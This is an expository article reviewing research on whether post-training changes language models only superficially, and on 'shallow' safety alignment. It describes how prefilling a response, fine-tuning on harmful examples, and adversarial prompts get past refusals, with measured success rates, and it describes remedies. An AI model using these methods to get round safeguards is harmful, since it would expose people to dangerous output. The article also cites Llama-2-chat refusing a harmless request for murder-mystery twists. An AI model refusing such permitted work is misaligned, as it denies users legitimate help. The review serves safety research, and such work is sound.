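# Superficial alignment and shallow safety alignment: the evidence from LIMA, URIAL and token-shift studies

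## The superficial alignment hypothesis and the LIMA experiment

Developers build an AI chat assistant such as ChatGPT in two broad stages. They first train a language model on an enormous quantity of text, then train it on far less material until it answers questions and follows instructions instead of merely continuing the text it receives. The superficial alignment hypothesis, which a team mostly from Meta AI put forward in May 2023, holds that the assistant's abilities come mostly from the first stage and that the second changes little beyond the style of its replies. The hypothesis matters for safety as well as engineering, because developers also use the second stage to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests.

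### From base model to assistant

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. These probabilities are called its next-token distribution. To write, the model samples a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, adjusts the model to predict each next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model.

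A base model often contains the information needed to answer a question but doesn't give a useful answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base completing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produced George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a note about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

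Post-training is everything done after pretraining to turn a base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still predicts the next token, but now on example prompts with good responses, which it learns to imitate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows. People choose the better of two responses, a separate reward model learns from their choices to score any response, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely. SFT trains the model towards one given answer, token by token, while RLHF works on whole responses and also teaches the model what to avoid. Since late 2024, developers have added large amounts of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, which was not part of the 2023 debate.

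One way to measure how far post-training has moved a model is to compare its next-token distributions before and after. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg, and only three first tokens are possible: "Place", "I" and "How". The assistant gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The base model gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, because it also assigns a high probability to a list of further questions. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the assistant from the base model is 0.8 ln(4) + 0.1 ln(1/3) + 0.1 ln(1/5), or about 0.84. A few words later the two models might nearly agree, with 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 against 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a divergence of only about 0.04. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero.

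### The hypothesis and its parts

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pretraining text contains forum quarrels, sales copy, short stories and patient explanations, and a base model can continue any of them. On this view, alignment narrows this range to the kind of text that a helpful assistant would write.

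The hypothesis combines a claim about where a model's abilities come from with a claim about what alignment does. Zhou and colleagues inferred that if alignment is largely a matter of style, "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a base model. Their experiment tests this inference.

The wording is loose, and later papers have tightened it in different ways. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) restates the first claim as saying that knowledge comes "entirely" from pretraining. The original says "almost entirely", which is harder to refute because nobody has said how much "almost" allows. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) object that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" lack precise definitions, and they redefine the hypothesis in terms of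 the shortest program that adapts a model to a task.

"Alignment" also has more than one meaning. In the LIMA paper it means turning a base model into a usable assistant. In AI safety it more often refers to whether a system has good values and would act on them under pressure, and a pleasant, well-formatted assistant might fail that test badly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write "adapted" instead to avoid the confusion. A reader commenting on *MetaAI*, a critical LessWrong post about the LIMA paper, pointed out a related ambiguity in "99.7% aligned". It could mean that 99.7% of replies are what the developer wanted, which leaves about one bad reply in 300, a horrifying rate if a single bad reply could be catastrophic. It could also mean 99.7% confidence that no input will ever bring out a harmful reply, which the reader would happily accept. Zhou and colleagues measured something close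 to the share of good replies.

### The LIMA experiment

Zhou and colleagues started from LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on exactly 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in all. They used SFT alone, with no RLHF. The examples came from these sources:

- 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, half of them on science and technology
- 200 how-to articles from wikiHow
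- 150 pieces of creative writing from a Reddit community
- 200 prompts and responses that the researchers wrote themselves
- 50 tasks from an existing dataset, Super-Natural Instructions, some of them lightly edited to match the house style

LIMA used strict criteria to select its training data. A Stack Exchange answer had to be the top answer to its question, with a score of at least 10 and a length between 1,200 and 4,096 characters, and it could not use the first person. The prompts varied widely, but the responses had a consistent tone. As training went on, the model got worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange text while the graded quality of its answers rose, so the team chose the final version manually, using 50 development prompts.

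The LIMA team tested the model on 300 new prompts, 230 of their own and 70 from Reddit. Crowd workers saw LIMA's response beside another model's and chose the better one, or said neither was significantly better. The other models' responses, all sampled in April 2023, came from OpenAI's GPT-4 and its older DaVinci003, Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude, and a version of LLaMA 65B that the team had fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset.

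In the paper's headline result, raters judged LIMA's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%. These figures count ties as successes, and the table gives the full split. Its last column is *MetaAI*'s estimate of how raters would vote if they couldn't declare a tie, assuming that preferences follow a bell curve with the ties in the middle.

| Rival | LIMA preferred | Neither clearly better | Rival preferred | LIMA's estimated share without ties |
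|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 64% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 29% |

This is still a respectable showing for 1,000 examples in 2023. It is some way from parity with the best model of the day.

The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They found that 88% met the request and rated half of the 50 excellent. Most of the prompts resembled something in the training set, so the researchers assembled 20 that did not. LIMA's answers met the request for 80% of these.

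LIMA's original fine-tuning data contained no multi-turn dialogues, and the model lost track of the conversation within three exchanges in 6 of 10 live chats. Fine-tuning the base model again with 30 dialogues added raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1% and cut failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. In another trial, adding six examples with formatting constraints enabled LIMA to write a structured marketing plan, although its fine-tuning data contained no such plan.

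LIMA did less well on safety. Thirteen of its training prompts were toxic or malicious to some degree, and the researchers had written full or partial refusals for them. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that carried malicious intent. It refused to supply a celebrity's address, but when a user described a neighbour's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food that would "look natural", it recommended a drug. Ten prompts are too few to establish a failure rate, and Zhou and colleagues reported no version trained without the thirteen examples, so it is unclear how much those examples contributed to LIMA's refusals. They acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial products and that an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak response.

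### From few examples to the hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues concluded that their result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. I think a careful reader should accept the corollary, at least for chat, but not yet the hypothesis itself.

LIMA's success is consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis but doesn't establish it. If alignment only selects a format, a few examples should suffice, but a few examples could also suffice for a good chat assistant even if heavier post-training taught a model much more. A failure would have been more informative, since a false corollary would refute the hypothesis, as *MetaAI* points out in a reply to readers. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly criticizes this whole line of evidence because researchers infer that alignment is superficial from the fact that superficial methods can achieve it.

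The dialogue result is the best answer to this worry. Thirty conversations are far too few to teach a model conversation from scratch, so most of the ability must have been there already. This is a good argument about conversation, but extending it to all knowledge and capabilities requires more evidence. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* argues that LIMA and its successors mainly tested chat, where the changes a model needs are mostly cosmetic. Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its chat evaluation scores, but adds that these gains do not always carry over to harder capabilities.

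*MetaAI* criticizes LIMA's evaluation, noting that the paper reports no standard benchmark results, such as tests of general knowledge, common falsehoods or working code. The post argues that preference votes are a poor proxy for what users need and miss much of the purpose of RLHF, which is to make harmful or false output rare. A chatbot that abused one user in ten would still win the vote if its other answers were slightly better, even though it would be worse overall. The LIMA team also ran its 30 safety prompts only on LIMA, so readers can't tell whether its 80% score was good or bad for the time.

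Other work from 2023 supports the suspicion about votes. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), crowd workers rated models highly after fine-tuning on ChatGPT's outputs, but benchmarks showed no improvement over the base models. The fine-tuned models had picked up ChatGPT's fluent, confident style, but their factual accuracy stayed weak. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that overall preference scores under-represent factual errors and that assertive wording sways people's judgement of what is true. These findings weaken LIMA's votes as evidence of ability, but the hypothesis also predicts that a model would gain style and no ability from fine-tuning, as the models trained on ChatGPT's outputs did.

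Human votes still carry some information. Across ten models in *RSI Arena* (2026), human ratings correlated with benchmark progress at 0.73, though they correlated with answer length at 0.78. One reader of *MetaAI* called the critique overstated because benchmarks have their own problems, such as test questions leaking into training data. Another doubted that alignment training would change scores on general-knowledge tests at all. Jha and colleagues (2023) soon supplied some of the missing numbers in *LIMIT*, which gives the corollary some support. With two other base models, between 1,000 and 6,000 examples were enough for good performance on both traditional benchmarks and model-graded answers.

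The post also argues on theoretical grounds that fine-tuning on a small set of good responses cannot rule out a character who behaves well until some trigger and badly afterwards, because any such set is consistent with that character. A reader replied that eliminating bad responses was never part of the hypothesis. The author conceded that Zhou and colleagues had not defined "sufficiently" and might have meant only that replies would be safe 80% of the time.

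LIMA's ablations, experiments that vary one ingredient at a time, address part of this. The team fine-tuned a smaller LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples each, the model trained on varied Stack Exchange questions scored higher than the one trained on wikiHow's uniform "how to" questions, although the two sources differ in other ways too. Filtering Stack Exchange for quality and style raised the score by half a point. Using up to sixteen times as much filtered data did not improve it. So the choice of the 1,000 examples mattered, and adding more of the same kind would probably not have helped.

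But the grading scale gives its top mark to answers that are easier to read because they use headings, bullet points or numbered lists. The score can therefore level off once a model has learned the format, regardless of any change in its knowledge or reasoning, so the ablations cannot replace the missing benchmarks.

LIMA's comparisons with GPT-4, Claude, Bard and DaVinci003 also mix the effects of pretraining and post-training, because those models were all built on different base models from LIMA's. Only the Alpaca model shared LIMA's base, and it had no RLHF. A better test of what post-training changes would compare a base model with its own aligned version.

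## Token shifts between base and aligned models

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (December 2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington compared base and aligned models token by token. They wanted direct evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which LIMA had supported only through the quality of its answers.

### How the comparison works

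The method compares a base model with an aligned model built from it. The aligned model answers a prompt by greedy decoding, which means it always picks its most probable next token. At each position in the answer, the base model receives the prompt and the answer up to that point, and assigns probabilities to the next token. The researchers then check where the aligned model's token ranks in the base model's predictions. The position is unshifted if the token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower, because the base model would rarely have produced that token.

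For example, when asked who created Superman, the chat version of Llama 2 named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, "two American comic book artists and writers". At the position where it produced "artists", it gave that token a probability of 48% and "writers" 45%. Given the same preceding text, the base model ranked "writers" first at 58% and "artists" third at 13%, so the position is classed as marginal.

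Across 1,000 prompts, the token generated by the chat version of Llama-2-7B was the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. In the ICLR version of their paper, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024) also give figures for two more pairs of base and aligned models, in which the aligned models were trained with SFT but not RLHF.

| Base model | Aligned model | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
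|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

The two models' predictions also become more similar as an answer goes on. The KL divergence between them falls, and the base model's probability for the aligned model's token rises until it is close to 1 near the end. Soon after the fifth position, the aligned model's token ranks better than fifth on average in the base model's predictions.

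Factual words are mostly at unshifted positions. When a user asked for the smallest breed of dog, "Chihuahua" was also the base model's top prediction, and the details of the dog's weight and length were at unshifted positions too. Given only the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could write the rest of the answer fluently. Lin and colleagues concluded that the base model had the knowledge before post-training and that a suitable opening is enough to bring it out.

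Llama-2-chat received its official template, with instructions to be helpful, respectful and honest, while the base model received only the question under a heading. Some of the measured shift may therefore come from these instructions rather than from training.

### Is a refusal a matter of style?

Many of the frequently shifted words are stock customer-service language. "Hello", "Thank" and "Great" open an answer politely, "Here" introduces a list, and "Rem", the first fragment of "Remember", begins a closing caution. For all three model pairs, the list of shifted tokens starts with the end-of-text token, which fits the tendency of base models to keep writing after they have answered.

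But the lists also contain "cannot", "sorry" and "apolog", the start of "apologize". The project page, *Alignment as Token Distribution Shifts* (2023), classes safety disclaimers as stylistic tokens, along with discourse markers and transitional words, and puts these tokens at about 5–8% of positions. It has no separate category for refusals.

Treating refusals as a matter of style is hard to defend. A model that writes "Hi" instead of "Hello" can still give the same answer, but one that writes "I cannot" instead of "Sure" gives the user no answer at all. In one of the paper's own case studies, a user asked for a good twist for a murder mystery. Llama-2-70B-chat replied that it could not promote harmful activities, including murder mysteries, and suggested a scavenger hunt. The base model, with a suitable prompt, offered ten twists. A disclaimer at the end of a full answer is closer to style,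 since the reader can skip it.

Refusals add no knowledge, so they don't contradict the hypothesis's claim about where knowledge comes from. The claim that alignment teaches only a format is harder to defend, because whether to help someone is a decision about conduct. Of the qualities that Lin and colleagues measured, safety showed the widest gap between Llama-2-7B and its chat version. On a scale from 1 to 5, the base model scored 1.57 with a bare prompt and the chat version scored 5.00.

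### A prompt in place of post-training

If alignment mostly supplies openings, connectives and list formats, a prompt might supply them just as well. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), which leaves the model's weights unchanged. It puts a system prompt and three example questions with answers before the user's question. The system prompt describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant that may decline some requests. The prefix is 1,011 tokens long and is the same for every question.

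The researchers restyled the answers to resemble ChatGPT's. The answer to a question about renewable energy has a cheerful greeting, a numbered list with a short explanation of each item, and a friendly summary. Another answer explains how a detective can obtain a confession without violating a suspect's rights. The third, to a question about how to torture a friend who stole money, is a sympathetic refusal that suggests going to the authorities.

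GPT-4 rated the answers to 800 ordinary prompts for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the answers to 200 malicious prompts for safety. Both used a scale of 1 to 5, and the table gives the averages over the six qualities. The 70-billion-parameter models ran in compressed form.

| Base model | Bare prompt | With URIAL | Official aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|
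| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Human annotators compared answers from base Mistral-7B with URIAL and from Mistral-7B-Instruct on 100 prompts. They preferred the URIAL answer in 20.0% of cases and the Instruct answer in 8.9%, and saw no difference in the rest. URIAL also avoided some damage from fine-tuning. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct's answer to one question was that Facebook had not changed its company name, while the base model with URIAL answered correctly.

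Style accounts for part of these scores, since Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18 with ordinary examples in a plain style. URIAL also raised Llama-2-7B's safety score from 1.57 to 4.29, and a longer version with eight examples raised it to 4.97. These results suggest that the base model could already refuse and needed only a prompt to do so. Lin and colleagues said that coding, mathematics and agents might still need fine-tuning.

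URIAL did less well on MT-Bench, an outside benchmark in which GPT-4 grades the answer to a question and then the answer to a follow-up, each from 1 to 10. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested it on nine base models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, and the official aligned version had the higher average for all nine. On the first question, URIAL scored higher only for Llama-2-70B and the first version of Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. These four pairs show the range.

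| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, official version | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The second turn may be weak because URIAL's examples are all single exchanges. LIMA also needed a few dialogues to learn conversation. Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation by adding two-turn examples. The second-turn score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, about a point below the official version's 7.73. Better examples also improved the first-turn score without closing the gap, and adding more of them stopped helping after 10 to 30.

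They also found that some of URIAL's success came from the decoding settings. With greedy decoding and a penalty on repeated words, a later version of the Mistral-7B base model scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. This is good evidence for the modest form of the hypothesis, because an untuned base model can already follow many instructions without examples in its prompt. Post-training does add consistency, since the official post-trained version performed about equally well under every decoding setting, while the base model's quality depended heavily on the setting.

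### From few shifts to little change

Lin and colleagues inferred from their counts that alignment "only affects a very minor part of base LLMs". This inference is questionable because the base model only predicts the next token in text generated by the aligned model. At position 50, its context includes 49 tokens from the aligned model, including any greeting, list number or refusal. Almost any language model will continue refusing after "I'm sorry, but I cannot", so later agreement depends on earlier shifts.

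If the base model wrote its own answer, it would soon diverge from the aligned model's text. Llama-2-7B and its chat version assign the highest probability to different tokens at 22.3% of positions. If these positions were randomly distributed, the base model would have a 0.777¹⁰, or about 8%, chance of reproducing the first ten tokens by greedy decoding. The real chance is probably lower, because the two models differ most at the start.

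The KL divergence makes the point precisely. Let *P* and *Q* be the probabilities that the aligned and base models give to a complete response *y* to some prompt. Each is a product of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum over positions:

$$\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}=\sum_{t}\log\frac{P(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{Q(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before position *t*. Averaging both sides over responses that the aligned model writes gives

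$$D_{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) of Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team prove in an appendix to *Sparse but Critical* that the divergence between whole responses is the expected sum of the per-token divergences. Because the divergences are summed rather than averaged, agreement at most positions cannot cancel disagreement at a few.

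At roughly the rate for Llama-2-chat, a 200-token answer would have 16 shifted positions. With a hypothetical divergence of 3 at each shifted position and 0.02 at each of the other 184, the total would be 48 + 3.68, or about 51.7. The average per token would be only 0.26, and the 16 shifted tokens would contribute 93% of the total. Yet a typical response from the aligned model would be e^51.7 (about 3 × 10²²) times as probable under that model as under its base, so the two models would almost never write the same answer.

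A large divergence doesn't prove that the change matters. The disagreement over "artists" and "writers" in the Superman answer adds about 0.44 by itself, and no reader would care which word came first. The total could also be the same whether sixteen changes are all greetings and list numbers or one of them is a refusal.

A low count of shifted tokens can also hide an important change, because a fact often takes up only a token or two. A model that had learned a corrected date might differ from its base at one position in 200. *ADEPT* (2025) applied the same rank comparison to continued pretraining, which is meant to add knowledge of a field, and describes the disruption to the token distribution as minimal even though the model learned the new material. So a low count is not evidence that training changed only style.

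### Swapping tokens between models

Researchers can test which shifts matter by swapping tokens between the two models and checking whether the result changes. Meng and colleagues did this in March 2026 for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Their main base model was Qwen2.5-32B, which they compared with one version trained with SimpleRL, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, and another trained with DAPO, which allows larger changes. The test problems came from AIME, a demanding American mathematics competition for school students.

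They first had each trained model write solutions, then compared the two distributions at every position using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence with a maximum of ln 2. More than 98% of positions showed almost no change after SimpleRL, and more than 83% after DAPO. So far, the result resembles Lin and colleagues' finding for chat.

In the swapping experiment, the base model wrote the solution, but the trained model supplied the next token wherever the two models' distributions differed by more than a set threshold. The researchers also ran the reverse, with the trained model writing and the base model supplying the tokens at those positions. The table gives the results for AIME 2024 and counts only swaps that changed the token.

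| Main writer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL model | Base model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO model | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Replacing about 4% of the base model's tokens with the SimpleRL model's choices roughly tripled the number of problems it solved, so that it did about as well as the SimpleRL model. The reverse swap removed the whole gain. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so no single token was decisive. Many of the swapped words would look interchangeable to a human reader, but they still changed how the solution developed.

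The trained model had to run alongside the base model at every step, both to identify where the two disagreed and to supply the better token. Knowing where to intervene is a large part of the skill, so this result does not show that the base model needed only 38 words of help to be competent.

Meng and colleagues also found that, at positions with a large divergence, the trained model's top token was already among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Training mostly reordered tokens that the base model already ranked highly. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 1%, although the researchers suspect that these tokens matter for the stronger results.

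This finding also shows a weakness in the three categories that Lin and colleagues used. They class any token in the base model's top three as unshifted or marginal, so their headline figure of 5–8% shifted tokens would leave out most of the changes that tripled the base model's score in mathematics.

Not all post-training changes so few tokens. Meng and colleagues also fine-tuned the same base model with SFT on 42,000 reasoning solutions. The resulting model diverged from the base model at many more positions, throughout the response, and more often chose tokens outside the base model's top three. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which applies Lin and colleagues' ranking method to mathematics and reasoning, likewise reports much smaller shifts from reinforcement learning than from SFT. In the 2023 chat comparison, however, the two models trained with SFT alone had fewer shifted tokens than Llama-2-chat,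 which was also trained with RLHF. The kind of data and the task probably matter as much as the training method.

The swapping experiments offer considerable support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Nearly all the tokens that made the difference were already among the base model's top candidates, and the base model could continue competently from the trained model's tokens. Both results are what one would expect if pretraining supplied the mathematical knowledge and reinforcement learning only taught the model to select from it.

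Critics can answer that reasoning is mostly selection. A club chess player often has the grandmaster's move among the three they are considering, and still loses. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly holds that a small fraction of token positions determines the course of a mathematical derivation. Its training method uses the margin between the two top-ranked tokens, and it improved on standard reinforcement learning by 6.55 and 4.75 points for two small base models. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the gap between base and chat models is stylistic but argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial. On the token evidence alone, the critics have the stronger argument about size, because changing 4% of the tokens can determine whether a model solves a problem.

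## Shallow safety alignment and how it differs from superficial alignment

Changing a few tokens matters most in refusals, because the opening words of a response usually determine whether the model will help. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training at the time mainly affected these opening words. They call safety alignment shallow if it changes the base model's next-token distribution mainly over the first few tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. A model with deep safety alignment would return to refusing even after starting a harmful response.

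Shallow training can look complete from outside. Split a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* into its first token and the rest:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Suppose the base model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.6 and, given that token, gives the rest a probability of 0.99. (No long text is that predictable, but the numbers keep the arithmetic simple.) The whole answer then has a probability of 0.594. If safety training lowers the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the whole answer's probability falls to 0.00099, so a tester who simply asks will see it about once in a thousand tries. But anyone who can set the first token will still get the rest 99% of the time, as before training.

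Prefilling means setting the opening tokens of a model's response. Anyone who runs an open model can do it, and in 2024 Anthropic offered it to Claude users as a way to steer the model.

### Evidence from Llama-2 and Gemma

Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and their official chat versions on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 graded each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

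The chat versions refused in very uniform language. Llama's refusals opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma's with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Even the base models usually continued a refusal when prefilled with an opening of this kind. Without a prefill, the Llama base model answered harmfully 68.6% of the time and the Gemma base model 85.4%. Prefilling "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced these rates to 2.1% and 1.0%, while "I apologize" alone reduced both to about 14%.

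Safety training could therefore work mainly by changing the first few tokens of a response, and a second measurement suggests that it does. The team used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had lost its safeguards to generate harmful answers to all 330 instructions, then computed the KL divergence between each chat model and its base at every position along these answers. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Prefilling responses with the start of a harmful answer confirmed the danger. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful responses in 42.1% of cases after 5 prefilled tokens and 57.0% after 40.

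Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs quickly removed most of its refusals. The rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two update steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens of a response.

The best evidence that these early changes matter comes from repeating the harmful fine-tuning with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens and a weak one on the rest. The harmful rate ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after standard fine-tuning. A weak penalty at every position barely helped, leaving the rate at 86.2%.

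Harmless data can also weaken refusals. After standard fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the harmful rate was 23.4%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the chat model had learned to open ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the summaries start directly. Correcting that habit takes large updates to how the model opens its answers, which may also disturb its refusals. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps alone lowered the rate to 3.8%, so the penalty on early changes accounts for little of the improvement.

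### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues attribute the shortcut to gaps in the training material. People who write responses for SFT don't naturally write half a harmful answer and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so training has little chance to penalize harmful text later in the response.

Their remedy adds the missing cases to training. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on them. Half the time the model learned to refuse from the start, and otherwise it learned to refuse after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also included ordinary requests paired with the model's original answers, which helped preserve its usefulness. The table gives the share of harmful responses under several attacks.

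| Attack | Original chat model | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Many sampling settings tried | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

The model became slightly less useful. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on general instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. But after deliberately harmful fine-tuning, it still gave harmful responses more than half the time.

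The model had also received extra safety training, which might have explained the gains by itself. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the same chat model and safety data. A 25-token prefill still succeeded 75.3% of the time after further training on ordinary refusals, compared with 3.8% after training on refusals that follow a harmful start. The difference therefore came from training the model to turn back to refusal.

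The remedy was weaker when the harmful text came after the response had begun as a refusal, and attacks then succeeded 18.4% of the time. Training on interruptions at varied points in the response lowered that rate to 2.7%. The original remedy had mostly taught the model to recover from harmful text at the start of a response rather than anywhere in it.

### Why safety training concentrates on the opening

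Lyu and colleagues also offer an explanation for shallowness in SFT. For each target token, the training loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the model's probability for that token. The gradient on the token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, this factor is 0.95. If it then gives a later word a probability of 0.98, because the refusal is already under way, the factor is only 0.02, so the later word contributes little to training.

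They prove that, under certain conditions, this keeps late tokens close to the base model throughout SFT. The proof also covers direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each later token. But the probabilities they measured rose sharply after the opening and then levelled off at around 0.5, which would make the push at later tokens weaker but not negligible.

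A second explanation is based on how often a model reaches a given point in a response. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) shows that a change at some position affects the overall rate of aligned responses in proportion to the probability of the text before it. If a model starts a harmful answer once in a thousand responses, perfect recovery from that start can raise the overall rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. This generalises Qi and colleagues' point about RLHF. Huang and colleagues also found that after later fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, the model relearns safe behaviour faster than it first learned it, so some effect of the earlier safety training remains.

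Some researchers argue that shallowness is inherent to how models are trained. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves that gradient-based alignment concentrates on the positions where harm is decided and vanishes beyond them. For example, if the first sentence already determines how harmful a response is, changing the tenth cannot affect the response's score. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the weakness to token-by-token training, whichever alignment method is used.

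These arguments explain why the usual objectives and data give shallow results. They don't rule out deeper safety from different training, and the 256 examples are evidence that it is possible. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, achieved it differently, by changing the order of the training data. They started with three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose built-in refusals had been removed. They ranked preference pairs from easy to hard, counting a pair as easy if the model's answer before this training was closer to the safe response than to the unsafe one. They then ran DPO in three stages of increasing difficulty, each using the previous stage's model as its reference model.

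To measure depth, Kumar and colleagues took unsafe responses and calculated how much training had lowered the log-probability of each token. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with standard DPO (making a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely) and 9.0 with the staged curriculum (about 8,100 times less likely). On unfamiliar harmful prompts, harmful responses fell from 23.5% to 9.9%.

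However, suppressing one harmful text is easier than making a model refuse. Standard DPO already made those later tokens much less likely, but prefilling still succeeded in 34% to 60% of cases, depending on the model, presumably because the model could continue with other harmful words. With the curriculum, the range fell to 15% to 29%, which still leaves many failures.

Late in 2026, two more methods changed where safety training takes effect. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports that they diverge strongly from the base model throughout responses to safety prompts, but only a little on general prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a request before deciding. Divergence spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades, so the method moves the critical point without making every later token diverge from the base model.

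Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three training methods on three models and found that how a model computes a refusal depends on the method as well as the safety data. On this evidence, shallowness results from training and can be corrected, though nobody has yet shown a complete correction. In June 2026, *Beyond Safe Data* still described deep alignment as an open challenge.

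### Comparing the three claims

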